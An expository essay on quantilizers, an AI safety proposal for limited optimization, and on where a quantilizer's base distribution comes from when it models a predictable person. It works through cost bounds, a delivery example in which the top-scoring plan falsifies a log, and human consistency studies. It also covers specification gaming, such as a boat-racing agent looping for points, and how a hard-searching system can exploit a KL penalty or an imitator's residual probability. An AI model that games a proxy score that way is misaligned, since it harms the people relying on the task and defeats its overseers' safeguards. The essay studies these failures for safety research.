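# Where a quantilizer's base distribution comes from when it is meant to model human behaviour

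## Quantilization and the problem of a predictable person

A quantilizer is a proposed AI system that picks its action at random from the best-scoring part of a fixed probability distribution over actions. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced the idea in a 2016 workshop paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*. A maximizer takes the highest-scoring action it can find, and an imitator does what a person would have done. A quantilizer falls between the two, choosing from the better-scoring actions that a person might have taken.

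A quantilizer draws its actions from a base distribution, written γ. Every safety guarantee about quantilizers compares the quantilizer with γ, so a quantilizer is only as trustworthy as its base. The usual suggestion is that γ should give each action the probability that a human would take it. This causes a problem when γ accurately models one particular person. People are often predictable, and if γ puts nearly all its probability on one action, the quantilizer has almost nothing to choose from. Researchers have offered several quite different answers to where the missing variety could come from and whether any source of it is safe, but the problem remains open.

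### Why a flawed score is dangerous to maximize

Designers rarely manage to specify everything they want from a system, so they specify a proxy score (U) and hope that actions that do well on U also achieve what they want. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects cases where this failed. A program trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners got its best score by circling endlessly to hit the same boost, and never finished the race. Simulated creatures evolved to walk fast grew long legs and fell over, which counted as high velocity.

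These failures have a common mechanism. U may track what people care about quite well among ordinary actions, but when it overrates an action, that action moves up the ranking, and a maximizer takes whatever is at the top. The harder the maximizer searches, the more likely it is to choose an action that ranks first because of an error in U. Taylor's example is a system tasked with making money on the stock market that takes no account of whether it causes a crash.

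We can split the true value of an action into the part that U measures and the part that it omits. We call the omitted harm c(a) and assume for now that it is never negative. Nobody knows c, because anyone who did would have included it in U.

### The q-quantilizer and its cost bound

For a number q between 0 and 1, a q-quantilizer ranks all actions by U and keeps the top-ranked actions whose total probability under γ is q. It then picks one of them at random, in proportion to their probabilities under γ. If γ gives ten actions a probability of 0.1 each, a 0.2-quantilizer picks one of the two best with equal chance. At q = 1 it keeps every action and samples from γ, which is imitation. As q shrinks towards 0, it approaches always choosing the best-scoring action that has nonzero probability under γ. It never picks an action with probability zero under γ, whatever the value of q.

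The quantilizer gives an action above the line probability Q(a) = γ(a)/q and an action below it Q(a) = 0. An action that straddles the line gets the remaining probability. Carey orders tied actions arbitrarily, while *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) shares the probability among them in proportion to γ. The choice of rule doesn't affect anything below.

The safety guarantee follows from one fact about this construction: no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ. So for every action Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q. Multiply both sides by c(a), which keeps the inequality because c(a) is not negative, and add up over all actions:

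Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a)·c(a)

The left side of this cost bound is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the expected cost of sampling from γ. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of Taylor's work, gives the bound as at most 10 times the base distribution's expected cost for a 0.1-quantilizer and at most 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer.

The bound is attractive because nobody has to know which actions are harmful, how harmful they are, or why U misses the harm, as long as someone who sampled from γ would rarely do much damage. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a long essay on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act in, compares this to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely fine, even if nobody can vouch for any single apple, whereas a maximizer with a bad enough score might pick the rotten one.

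Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal when all you know about the cost is that γ has a low expected cost. If you require that your system's expected cost never exceed 1/q times γ's, whatever the cost function turns out to be, then no way of choosing actions gets a higher expected U than the q-quantilizer. To see why, suppose another rule gives some action a* a probability greater than γ(a*)/q. If a* is the only harmful action, and its cost is scaled so that γ's expected cost is 1, then the rule's expected cost is more than 1/q, which breaks the limit. Every acceptable rule must therefore give each action a probability of at most γ(a)/q. The way to get the most U under this cap is to fill the best action up to its limit, then the next best, and so on until the probability runs out, which is what a quantilizer does. A commenter on the forum thread *Explained simply quantilizers*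 regards this theorem as the important part of the work. Developers commonly keep a system close to some trusted behaviour. Those who train language models on human feedback, for example, usually add a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The theorem identifies which kind of closeness to require when the cost is unknown.

The assumption that cost is never negative matters because people's ordinary behaviour may have benefits that U fails to register, and a quantilizer may discard the actions that had them. Carey found that when the unregistered part of an action's value has no upper or lower limit, only plain imitation comes with any guarantee. When it has a lower limit but no upper one, either imitation or outright maximization has a better guarantee than anything in between. MIRI lists two more weak points. The first is that ordinary actions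 may tend to have very high or very low expected utility, so that γ itself is no longer a low-cost baseline. The second is repetition. Two choices in a row, each made by a separate 1/8-quantilizer, can make a harmful pair of actions 64 times as likely as under γ, while a single 1/8-quantilizer over pairs could make it only 8 times as likely. The obvious remedy, which the examples below use, is to treat a whole plan as one action.

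Carey also tried the method on three small control tasks, with recorded human play as the base and a deliberately misleading score. In one task, a car had to get out of a valley, and the score rewarded it for being far to the right. In another, a simulated robot had to hop forward, and the score rewarded it for leaning. The third was a pinball game in which a player can run up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The maximizer exploited the score in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better than it each time. A 0.01-quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied. Five training runs per method on toy problems are weak evidence, but they suggest that quantilizers improve on imitation less reliably than they improve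 on maximization.

### Why human behaviour was the natural base

*Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions come from. Nobody can write down by hand a distribution over every action a capable system might take and be confident that it is harmless on average. Human behaviour looks like a ready-made answer, because people act every day and mostly don't cause catastrophes. MIRI's announcement suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them, and describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. The score favours good outcomes, and the quantilizer seldom picks strategies that humans would be unlikely to try, such as lowering the cancer rate by giving patients some other fatal illness, because those strategies have so little probability under γ.

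Taylor's paper considers learning the human distribution, so that no one has to write it by hand. One would train a model on actions that people took and use its probabilities as γ. Such a model is a predictor, and the records it learns from are demonstrations.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, give a more recent reason for this choice. They explain why they think six published arguments fail to show that a very advanced learning algorithm, trained to imitate humans, would be an extinction risk. If they are right, a faithful imitation of people is about as safe as a starting point can be. But their argument covers only imitation, and a quantilizer also selects among the imitated actions. Their argument is also stronger when the imitation is more accurate, but accuracy is what starts to cause problems for the base distribution.

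### The question of 2019

In 2019 a commenter in an online discussion of quantilization asked where the base distribution was supposed to come from. The commenter suggested that if it came from very good machine learning applied to humans, the prediction would probably be that the human will do some action X with near certainty. If the machine learning was not very good, the probability it spread over other actions would reflect the algorithm more than the human.

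Both halves of the question raise problems. A good predictor may undermine one attraction of quantilizing over human behaviour, the idea that a one-in-a-million quantilizer would pick among the best of a million plans that a person might come up with. If the same person faced the same decision a million times, under the same conditions and with no memory of the earlier rounds, they might well produce the same plan nearly every time, leaving the quantilizer with little to choose from.

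The poor predictor does put some probability on actions other than the most likely one. But the argument for γ was that people rarely do terrible things, which is a claim only about human behaviour. If a model gives a strange action some probability because it had little data, or because its architecture smooths over distinctions that matter, human caution doesn't limit that probability. The quantilizer will then multiply it by up to 1/q.

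The claim about good predictors does not always hold. If someone decides by tossing a coin, even a perfect predictor would give each side a probability of one half. How much spread remains depends on how fully the person's behaviour is determined by what the predictor can observe. When a competent adult decides carefully and for good reasons, plausibly very little remains, and these are the decisions one would most like to hand to a machine. The commenter saw one way out, that the person might act unpredictably on purpose to help the quantilizer, but asked how anyone was supposed to do that. The replies suggested changing the circumstances in which the person decides, looking to plans that merely did not occur to them, or building a distribution that needs no model of a human.

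### The delivery example

A small example shows how much a quantilizer loses when the person is predictable. Ana manages deliveries for a company, and tomorrow she will be short of vans. She can reschedule the drivers (plan A), use a second depot (plan B) or falsify the delivery log (plan C). The company's score, U, is the number of parcels the log shows as delivered on time, so C scores highest, then B, then A. C does 1 unit of harm that U doesn't measure, and A and B do none. B is therefore the best plan, because it scores higher than what Ana usually does and harms nobody.

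Ana nearly always reschedules the drivers. A good predictor assigns a probability of 0.9999 to A, 0.00009 to B and 0.00001 to C. The table shows what a quantilizer does with this base distribution at different values of q.

| q | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Expected cost | Multiple of the base's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.9999 | 0.00009 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 100 |
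| 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10,000 |
| 0.00001 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100,000 |

In a million draws from the predictor, about 999,900 are A, 90 are B and 10 are C. A 0.01-quantilizer keeps the 10,000 best draws, which are the 10 Cs, the 90 Bs and 9,900 As, and picks one of those at random. So it still reschedules the drivers 99% of the time, even though it nominally selects from the top 1% of human behaviour. It stops choosing plan A only when q falls to 0.0001, and then it uses the second depot 90% of the time and falsifies the log the other 10%.

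The cost bound holds with equality in every row, because the one harmful plan also has the highest score, which is the worst case the theory allows. But by the time the quantilizer is useful, both the bound and the actual expected cost are 0.1. *Embedded Agency* warns that making a quantilizer stricter seems to improve its performance while raising the risk, until it fails, possibly suddenly. The failure is sudden in the last two rows, where tightening the quantilizer from 0.0001 to 0.00001 raises the chance of a falsified log from one in ten to certainty.

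The pattern is general. Let δ be the total probability that γ gives to actions which score higher than the favourite, the single most likely action. In Ana's case δ is 0.00009 + 0.00001 = 0.0001. When q is larger than δ, all the higher-scoring actions fit inside the top fraction with room to spare, and together they get a probability of δ/q. When q is δ or smaller, they fill the top fraction completely, and the favourite drops out. So the quantilizer leaves the favourite for something better with probability

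min(1, δ/q).

(If q is so large that the top fraction reaches below the favourite, the quantilizer will sometimes pick a lower-scoring action too. Nobody gains from that, and it cannot happen with Ana, whose favourite is already at the bottom of the ranking.)

By the same calculation, the higher-scoring actions keep the proportions they had under γ as long as q is at least δ. Ana's predictor rates B nine times as likely as C, so when the quantilizer departs from plan A, it is nine times as likely to choose B, the depot, as C, whether q is 0.01 or 0.0001. Lowering q within this range makes departures more frequent but no safer. Lowering it below δ makes them less safe, because the cutoff starts to exclude B while C remains.

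Carey's version of the guarantee shows when a smaller q helps. If γ's expected cost is at most k, then a q-quantilizer's expected true performance is at least its expected U minus k/q. Suppose Ana's favourite scores 0, and let g be the average score of the better plans, in the same units as cost. For any q from 1 down to δ, the quantilizer's expected U is gδ/q, so the guaranteed performance is (gδ − k)/q. If gδ is greater than k, a smaller q improves the guarantee. If gδ is less than k, a smaller q worsens it, and plain imitation is best. With δ at 0.0001 and g at 1, the company would have to know that Ana's everyday conduct has an expected hidden cost below 0.0001 before choosing a smaller q. It does know this in the example, which stipulates that rescheduling drivers costs nothing. A real company would have to allow for the chance that plan A overworks someone or breaks a contract, and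 there are few managers for whom anyone could vouch for a figure that small. The more predictable the person, the smaller δ is and the harder this condition is to meet.

In the limit, the predictor gives plan A a probability of 1, so the base distribution is a point mass and δ is zero. The quantilizer then reschedules the drivers at every value of q, because no other plan has any probability to multiply. Its expected cost equals that of the base, so the guarantee still holds, but the quantilizer provides no benefit because it only selects what Ana was going to do anyway.

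*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) objects to quantilizers on other grounds. It groups them with methods that optimize less strongly. The idea behind these methods is that a system needs more optimization pressure to find a way of cheating its reward than to find the intended behaviour. The paper rejects them because they restrict all planning and execution, and it judges the added safety too small to justify that. This objection depends on a quantilizer performing worse than a maximizer. If the base distribution models a predictable person, the quantilizer may also perform no better than that person.

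### Four tests for a source of spread

Anyone who wants to keep human behaviour as the base needs a source of spread in the distribution. The calculation above suggests four questions to ask of each candidate source: whether the spread survives a better predictor, whether the resulting distribution has low expected cost, whether it gives better actions enough probability, and whether anyone can sample from it.

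A scheme that works only while predictors are mediocre will stop working as they improve. Suppose next year's model of Ana cuts the probabilities of B and C to a tenth of what they were. The quantilizer with q = 0.0001, which used to choose the depot nine times in ten, goes back to rescheduling the drivers 90% of the time, even though the quantilizer, the score and Ana herself haven't changed. If spread shrinks like this whenever the predictor gets more data, it was a measure of the predictor's lack of data. Any spread that remains under a better predictor may reflect a fact about the person or the world.

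The guarantee depends on the base distribution having a low expected cost, which is easy to forget when looking for ways to make the base more varied. If some technique made Ana's unusual plans a thousand times likelier, A would have a probability of 0.9, B 0.09 and C 0.01. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would then never choose plan A, and the permitted multiple would drop from 10,000 to 10. But it would still falsify the log 10% of the time, because the base's expected cost would be a thousand times higher. The wider spread does help with hidden costs in plan A, which the bound would multiply by only 10. It doesn't change the mix of depots and falsified logs. To improve that mix, a source of spread has to add more of the good alternatives than of the bad ones.

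Variety alone doesn't give better actions enough probability either. Only actions that score above the favourite count towards δ. If Ana's other actions are mistakes, such as misreading the roster or sending the wrong file, γ may be far from a point mass and still give the quantilizer nothing better than the favourite to choose. Even a plan that scores higher needs a reasonable share of the probability, because the q required to reach it depends on that share, and so does the multiple in the cost bound.

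The simplest approximation to a quantilizer is to draw N actions from γ and take the one with the highest score, which *Explained simply quantilizers* describes as almost as good as the real thing. This procedure has its own cost bound, with N in place of 1/q, because an action can win only if it is in the sample, and the probability of that is at most N·γ(a). With Ana's original predictor and N = 10,000, the procedure chooses plan A about 37% of the time, because often all ten thousand draws are A. It chooses B about 54% of the time and C a little under 10%. Ten thousand draws may be practical for one delivery plan, but sampling probably isn't practical if each draw is a detailed simulation of someone working for a month, or if δ is a thousand times smaller. Somebody then has to build a system that searches for good actions and still stays within the cap.

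How to do that is unsettled. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective*, a forum post, proposes a training objective that rewards a model for a high score and penalizes it for departing from the base. In its strictest form, the penalty depends on the largest ratio between the model's probability for any action and the base's, which is the same quantity that a quantilizer caps at 1/q. But a participant in an undated exchange on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls training a quantilizer an open problem. *Quantilization*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. These training methods also take the base distribution as given. If γ exists only as a description, such as all the plans Ana could have thought of, someone must first find a way to sample plans from it with the right probabilities.

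## Variation in one person's recorded behaviour

The most direct source of spread is the person's own record. If Ana uses the second depot on some days and reschedules the drivers on others, her records already contain both plans, so nobody has to work out which plans she could have made. The 2019 commenter assumed that a good enough predictor would find little such variety. Psychologists have evidence on this because they often ask people the same question twice.

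### How often people repeat their own choices

Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, asked people to choose between pairs of gambles for small sums. In the first experiment, the outcomes ranged from losing £1 to winning £5, and each participant answered the same 50 pairs four times in one session. The researchers excluded 11 people who seemed to be choosing at random. Among the other 155, two answers to the same pair matched 80.7% of the time. In the second experiment, 28 people answered a different set of gambles 12 times over three days in one week, and their answers matched 76.0% of the time. Spicer and colleagues cite earlier studies that found rates of 89.8% and 79%.

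People's choices might vary because the questions came in a different order each time, and a gamble may look better after a poor one than after a good one. To test this, Spicer and colleagues repeated some rounds in the same order and others in a different order. The order made no difference to how often people made the same choice again. So at least some of the variation seems to arise in the decision process itself, although the experimenters could not hold things like mood or attention fixed.

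In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) asked 1,052 American adults the same survey questions twice, about two weeks apart. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances, people gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. They also played economic games for real money, and their second choices differed from their first by an average of 21% of the available range.

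These matching rates are lower than the probability that someone picks their favourite. Suppose a person picks their favourite of two options with probability p and decides afresh each time. The probability that two answers match, because both are the favourite or both are the other option, is p² + (1 − p)². A matching rate of 80.7% then gives a p of about 0.89, and a rate of 76.0% gives about 0.86. On this simple model, people choose the option they usually reject between about one time in nine and one in seven.

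That would be enough variation for a quantilizer. Suppose Ana chose the depot (B) with probability 0.12 and falsified the log (C) with probability 0.00001, as before. A 0.12-quantilizer would use the depot almost every time and falsify the log with probability of about 0.00008. The cost bound would be about 8 times the base distribution's expected cost, compared with 10,000 times in the original example.

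But the same 80.7% average would result if people always made the same choice in about 61% of the pairs and tossed a coin for the other 39%. A quantilizer's base distribution would then be a point mass in three decisions out of five. Real choices do seem to be uneven in this way. In the first gambling experiment, people were more consistent when the two gambles differed more in expected value (average payoff). In three of the 50 pairs, one gamble was plainly better, and 155 of the 166 participants picked it at least 10 times out of 12. People vary most when they see little difference between the options. A quantilizer can still gain from those decisions if U reflects a difference that the person overlooks, but it can gain little when the person has a strong preference, whether or not that preference is wise.

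Practice also seems to reduce the spread. In both experiments people became more consistent over the rounds, but their choices didn't improve. In the first experiment, the rate at which they chose the gamble with the higher expected value fell by about 1.7 percentage points per round, as they moved towards whichever gamble was less likely to produce the worst outcome. If the same thing happens at work, a manager with a long-standing routine becomes easier to predict even when the routine isn't the best one available. A quantilizer would then be most useful to her just when her behaviour no longer includes alternatives for it to select. The comparison is loose because the participants never saw how their gambles turned out, whereas managers usually see what happens to the parcels.

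People are therefore not close to deterministic when they choose between small gambles or answer survey questions, which counts against the strongest version of the commenter's premise. Neither study covers the careful, consequential decisions that people would most like to delegate. But people choose more consistently when the options clearly differ, which suggests that they vary less in those decisions.

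### How a predictor learns someone's habits

A predictor that has little data on a person will spread its probability widely for that reason alone. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, show how this spread shrinks as the predictor gets more data on someone who behaves consistently. They begin with Boltzmann rationality, a standard model of human choice in which the probability of a course of action grows exponentially with its reward. In this model, every departure from the best option is a separate accident.

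In one example, someone walks to work by one of three routes. Route B is the shortest, but the person takes route A four days in a row. A human observer would expect route A on the fifth day, but the standard model still confidently predicts route B because it treats the four earlier choices as unrelated mistakes.

Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative assigns probabilities to policies. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, so it can represent a habit. Before the model has observed anyone, it sets

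p(π) ∝ exp(β·J(π)),

where J(π) is the expected total reward from following π, and β controls how strongly people favour better policies. Each observed action then raises the probability of the policies that made it likely, by Bayes' rule. To predict the next action, the model averages over all policies, weighted by their updated probabilities. After four days of route A, policies that favour A have most of the weight, and the model predicts A.

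A simplified calculation shows how quickly the spread goes. Ignore rewards, and start from the distribution over habits that Laidlaw and Dragan use for each situation in most of their experiments (a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.2 for every action). If Ana has three plans and has chosen plan A on all n days so far, the probability that she does something else tomorrow is

0.4 / (n + 0.6).

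This is about 0.67 before the first day, 0.087 after four days and 0.01 after forty. After 4,000 days, or about sixteen years of work, it reaches 0.0001, the figure in the original delivery example. If Ana instead used the depot on a random 30% of days, the same calculation would settle near 0.3.

Laidlaw and Dragan found the same pattern with simulated people who walked back and forth around an obstacle to pick apples. Each person had a usual side, and took it anywhere from half the time to every time. The model was particularly good at predicting the most consistent people. In one illustration, it could predict which way the person would go next after observing only six actions.

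They also tested the model on recordings of real people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. It adapted to a player within a single game of under three minutes, and predicted moves nearly as well as an imitation model trained on a separate set of human games. Boltzmann rationality predicted moves no better than random guessing. In some games a player kept making the same inferior move in the same situation, and the new model learned to predict that move while Boltzmann rationality kept predicting a different one.

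The reason for basing a quantilizer on human behaviour was that people rarely do terrible things. Boltzmann rationality predicts people no better than chance, so their record is not evidence that actions drawn from it would rarely be terrible. It does give better options more probability, and it would keep its spread however long Ana was observed rescheduling drivers. The policy model probably resembles the person much more closely, and it therefore puts most of its probability on the person's habits, including the bad ones.

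### Carey's experiments with recorded games

One can also quantilize over the recordings themselves, without using the probabilities, as Carey did in the 2019 experiments. The experimenter played all 901 recorded games used in the car task. The hopping task used 3,835 games, which Carey and a student volunteer played over about four hours. The pinball task used 380 games from an existing dataset of Atari play. To build a q-quantilizer, Carey ranked the games by the misleading score, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to imitate only those. The methods section gives values of q from 0.125 to 0.5, while the results cover 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01.

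Carey claims in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but it clearly beat plain imitation only at hopping, and even there values of q above 0.01 added little. Quantilization may have worked at hopping because the misleading score was informative among ordinary human games. Players who leaned forward more also tended to hop better, even though a maximizer that leans as far as it can falls over. In pinball, lowering q didn't reliably raise even the misleading score.

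Carey names two ways these systems differ from the theory. The network learns from only a sample of the base distribution, and it only approximates the games it imitates. Both differences grow as q shrinks. At q = 0.01 the top fraction contains about 38 hopping games, 9 car games and 4 pinball games, and four pinball games are probably too few for a network to learn much from.

In the hopping task, the system also discarded some of the variety it had learned. The networks predicted how likely the player was to push each joint forwards, backwards or not at all, but the simulated robot made the average predicted movement. If half of the recorded players had pushed a joint forwards and half backwards, the robot would have kept the joint still, which none of the players had done. Averaging can therefore produce actions that have zero probability under the base distribution, and the cost bound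 doesn't cover those actions.

Later work has improved the prediction of individuals, which these experiments lacked. Laidlaw and Dragan's model needs only minutes of a player's behaviour because it starts with information about what the game rewards. Park and colleagues extended prediction from games to the opinions of a thousand individual people, and the current version of their study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 language model. Neither project tested a quantilizer.

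### What counts as one action

How predictable people are also depends on how finely one describes what they do. Players of Carey's hopping game could push each of three joints in one of three ways at every step, giving 27 combinations. After ten steps there are about 200 trillion possible sequences, so two games will almost never match exactly, even if the player uses the same strategy in both.

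Most of this variety is useless. Suppose Ana announces her plan by email and the predictor models the exact text. It may spread its probability over a thousand wordings, all of which reschedule the drivers. The base is far from a point mass, but the quantilizer can only choose among ways of saying the same thing. If U counts parcels, all the wordings score the same. If U is a learned measure that happens to score certain phrases higher, the quantilizer will use its whole permitted multiple to make those phrases more likely.

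The obvious remedy is to group the wordings by plan and quantilize over plans. This preserves the cost bound as long as the system fills in the details by imitation. If the quantilizer chooses plan g with probability at most γ(g)/q, and then samples a detailed action a from the way the person carries out that plan, the probability of a is at most

(γ(g)/q) · γ(a | g) = γ(a)/q.

If the system instead searched for the highest-scoring way to carry out the plan, the details would have no such limit.

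The designer has to choose the groups without knowing which details are harmful. For example, a falsified log may differ from an honest one by a single number. If both are in a group called "reschedule the drivers", imitating Ana within the group keeps the falsified log as rare, relative to the honest one, as it was in her own behaviour. So coarse groups are fairly safe. But if a group contains both A and B, the quantilizer cannot prefer B, even if B is better.

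At the other extreme, Carey considers actions that vary continuously, such as the exact force on a joint. Each exact action has probability zero, so any method that picks a single action can do unlimited damage compared with the base distribution. A quantilizer's guarantee still holds, because the quantilizer picks at random from a region of actions whose total probability is q.

The number of steps in an action also matters, because the permitted multiples compound when a system quantilizes each step separately, as in the example of two 1/8-quantilizers. Over n steps the multiple can reach (1/q)ⁿ. Suppose a damaging fraud requires Ana to open an old log, change the delivery times and delete the backup, and she would take each step with probability 0.1 if she had taken the ones before it. Under the base, the whole fraud has probability 0.001. If each step raises the score, a system that applies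 a 0.1-quantilizer three times will commit the fraud with certainty. A 0.1-quantilizer over whole plans will commit it with probability at most 0.01.

Compounding is a problem only when harm depends on how the steps combine. If each step does damage independently of the others, the expected harms add up to at most 1/q times the base distribution's total, even if the system chooses step by step. Theorists have since extended quantilization to processes in which each action affects the next situation and each situation has its own unknown penalty, and found that an algorithm can compute the policy with the best guarantee in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Cases like the fraud remain unsolved, where the harm is a property of the whole plan and a list of the situations along the way would have to include much of the history to capture it.

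Treating a whole plan as one action also makes the person less predictable. If a plan involves 20 independent choices and Ana makes the usual choice each time with probability 0.89, she makes all 20 usual choices only about 10% of the time. This calculation overstates how much her plans vary, because people's departures from their usual choices are not independent. Laidlaw and Dragan built their model on the observation that someone who goes left around an obstacle once will probably go left again. Many of the departures will also be slips or trivial details. Still, a quantilizer that chooses whole plans may have useful variety to draw on even when the person's single choices look almost fixed.

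### Spread depends on what the predictor knows

How predictable someone's behaviour is can depend on how much the observer knows. A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, when a calibrated predictor gives plan B a probability of 0.3, Ana picks B on 30% of such occasions. A predictor can be perfectly calibrated even if it uses very little information about any particular day.

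Let x be the information the predictor has, and z something else that affects Ana's choice. An ideal predictor that sees only x gives each action the probability

γ(a | x) = Σ P(z | x) · γ(a | x, z),

where the sum runs over the possible values of z. Even if x and z together settle exactly what Ana will do, her choice will look random to a predictor that sees only x. Collecting more records of the same kind won't change this, because the predictor has already learned everything that x can reveal.

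Park and colleagues had a language model answer survey questions as a particular person would. Given only the person's demographic details, it matched 60.4% of their real answers, hardly better than the 59.3% from always guessing the most common answer. Given a two-hour interview and the person's answers to other questions as well, it matched 72.8%. The people and their answers were the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the added information. These figures measure accuracy, not the spread of a probability distribution, but a calibrated predictor that became this much more accurate would also have less spread.

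The simulations may still have considerable room to improve, because the 79.5% retest rate is not necessarily the limit on accuracy. People who answer twice can vary both times, while a predictor can choose their most likely answer every time. If each person answers each question with fixed probabilities, the best possible predictor would match between 79.5% and 89% of answers, depending on how evenly the inconsistency is distributed across questions.

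This offers a way around the 2019 commenter's dilemma between good and poor predictors, because a designer could train an excellent predictor and restrict what it sees. The spread in its predictions would then remain however much machine learning improved, and would reflect real frequencies in Ana's behaviour. The predictor is also easy to sample from. However, as companies record more about their employees, the designer will increasingly have to hide information on purpose, and that information may be what made Ana's choices sensible.

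### When the person had a reason

Now suppose Ana's behaviour does vary, because the second depot is open on only 30% of days. She uses it whenever it is open, reschedules the drivers whenever it is closed, and never falsifies the log. A predictor without information about whether the depot is open gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3, which exactly match how often she chooses each.

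But a system that samples from this distribution doesn't account for which days the depot is open. It chooses the depot 30% of the time, and the depot is closed on 70% of those days. So on 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of all days it sends drivers to a closed depot, which Ana never does. Quantilizing makes this worse if U also omits the closure, because B then always ranks above A and exactly fills the top 30% of the distribution. A 0.3-quantilizer therefore chooses B every day and sends drivers to a closed depot on 70% of days.

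The cost bound still holds, with equality, since 0.21/0.3 = 0.7, but the assumption that the base is as safe as Ana is false. The predictor has correctly learned how often she chooses each plan, but not which days she chooses it on, and her good record depended on matching the plan to the day.

Someone could tell the predictor when the depot is open. It would then be certain of B on open days and A on closed ones, which brings back the point mass. Or the designer could make U account for closures, and the 0.3-quantilizer would then choose B on open days and A on closed days, as Ana already does. Neither repair improves on Ana, and both require somebody to have identified the reason her choices vary. The human base was supposed to protect against harms that nobody had thought to put into U.

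Hiding information isn't always harmful. Suppose instead that the depot is open every day, and Ana uses it only on the 30% of days when she happens to think of it. The records of her choices and the base distribution look the same as before, but the results are very different.

| | Depot open on 30% of days, and Ana uses it whenever it is open | Depot open every day, and Ana uses it when she thinks of it |
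|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | A 0.7, B 0.3 | A 0.7, B 0.3 |
| Ana uses an open depot | 30% of days | 30% of days |
| Ana sends drivers to a closed depot | never | never |
| Sampling uses an open depot | 9% of days | 30% of days |
| Sampling sends drivers to a closed depot | 21% of days | never |
| 0.3-quantilizer uses an open depot | 30% of days | every day |
| 0.3-quantilizer sends drivers to a closed depot | 70% of days | never |

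In the second case, the quantilizer works as its supporters hope, taking a good plan that Ana uses occasionally and using it every day. This case can't be distinguished from the first by looking at the list of her past choices, because the difference lies in her reasons for making them.

We can't tell from the studies of consistency which case is more common. In the gambling experiments, the screen shows everything relevant to which gamble is better, so a person who answers differently in the next round isn't responding to a change in the options. This kind of variation is probably safe to sample. The two-week survey results are harder to interpret because Park and colleagues list both measurement error and real change among the possible causes of an inconsistent answer. At work, a manager's choices probably vary largely because orders, staff and roads vary. A designer can safely hide only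 information that is irrelevant to whether a plan is good, and identifying that information requires much of the knowledge that was missing from U.

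## Variation that comes from the predictor's ignorance

A predictor with only one week of Ana's records might reasonably give the second depot a probability of 0.1, even if Ana would never use it. The 2019 commenter saw no reason to trust this kind of spread.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) argues that more records don't eliminate this problem, although each day of records made such spread smaller in the earlier calculation about Ana's habits. In its argument, even an ideal learner with unlimited records keeps some probability on things the person would never do, and a system that searches hard for a high score can exploit that probability. The paper is about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. Developers often keep such a system close to an imitation of trusted behaviour by penalizing KL divergence.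 The argument needs only small changes to apply to quantilizers.

### How doubt gets into the base distribution

Like Laidlaw and Dragan's model, a Bayesian imitator averages over policies. Each policy ν is one hypothesis about the person and has a weight w(ν):

ξ(a) = Σ w(ν) · ν(a)

If an imitator puts half its weight on "Ana always reschedules the drivers" and half on "Ana always uses the depot", it gives each plan a probability of 0.5. The probabilities would be the same if Ana were known to choose between the plans by tossing a coin. Someone betting only on tomorrow's plan can ignore the difference, but it matters a lot for a quantilizer, because an Ana with a fixed habit would never use one of the plans, even though it has a probability of 0.5.

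Now suppose Ana would never falsify the log. The imitator's data have ruled out nearly every hypothesis under which she would, but the imitator still gives a weight of 0.00001 to one under which she always does so when vans are short. Plan C then has a probability of 0.00001, as in the delivery example, and a 0.00001-quantilizer will falsify the log every time. The cost bound still holds because it compares the quantilizer with the imitator, whose expected cost is 0.00001. Ana's own expected cost is zero, so the quantilizer's expected cost exceeds any multiple of hers.

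### KL divergence and the quantilizer's cap

The KL divergence of a distribution P from a base γ is

KL(P‖γ) = Σ P(a) · ln(P(a)/γ(a)).

The divergence is the average, over the actions that P picks, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each action is under P than under γ. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits (about 0.69 nats each) with logarithms to base 2. It is zero if P and γ are the same, and infinite if P ever picks an action that has zero probability under γ. Always using the depot has a divergence of 9.3 nats from Ana's original predictor, and always falsifying the log has a divergence of 11.5 nats.

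A q-quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as its base distribution does. Its KL divergence from the base is the average of the logarithms of these ratios, so it is at most ln(1/q). It equals ln(1/q) when the top fraction ends exactly between two actions. A limit of 10 nats corresponds to a q of about 1 in 22,000, and 20 nats to about 1 in 485 million.

A system can stay within the KL limit and still exceed the quantilizer's cap. Suppose it takes a one-in-a-billion action 40% of the time and otherwise follows the base distribution. That action is 400 million times as likely as under the base, but the KL divergence is only 7.6 nats because the other 60% of the system's choices bring the average down. A q-quantilizer is therefore under a stricter limit than a system allowed a KL divergence of ln(1/q) nats.

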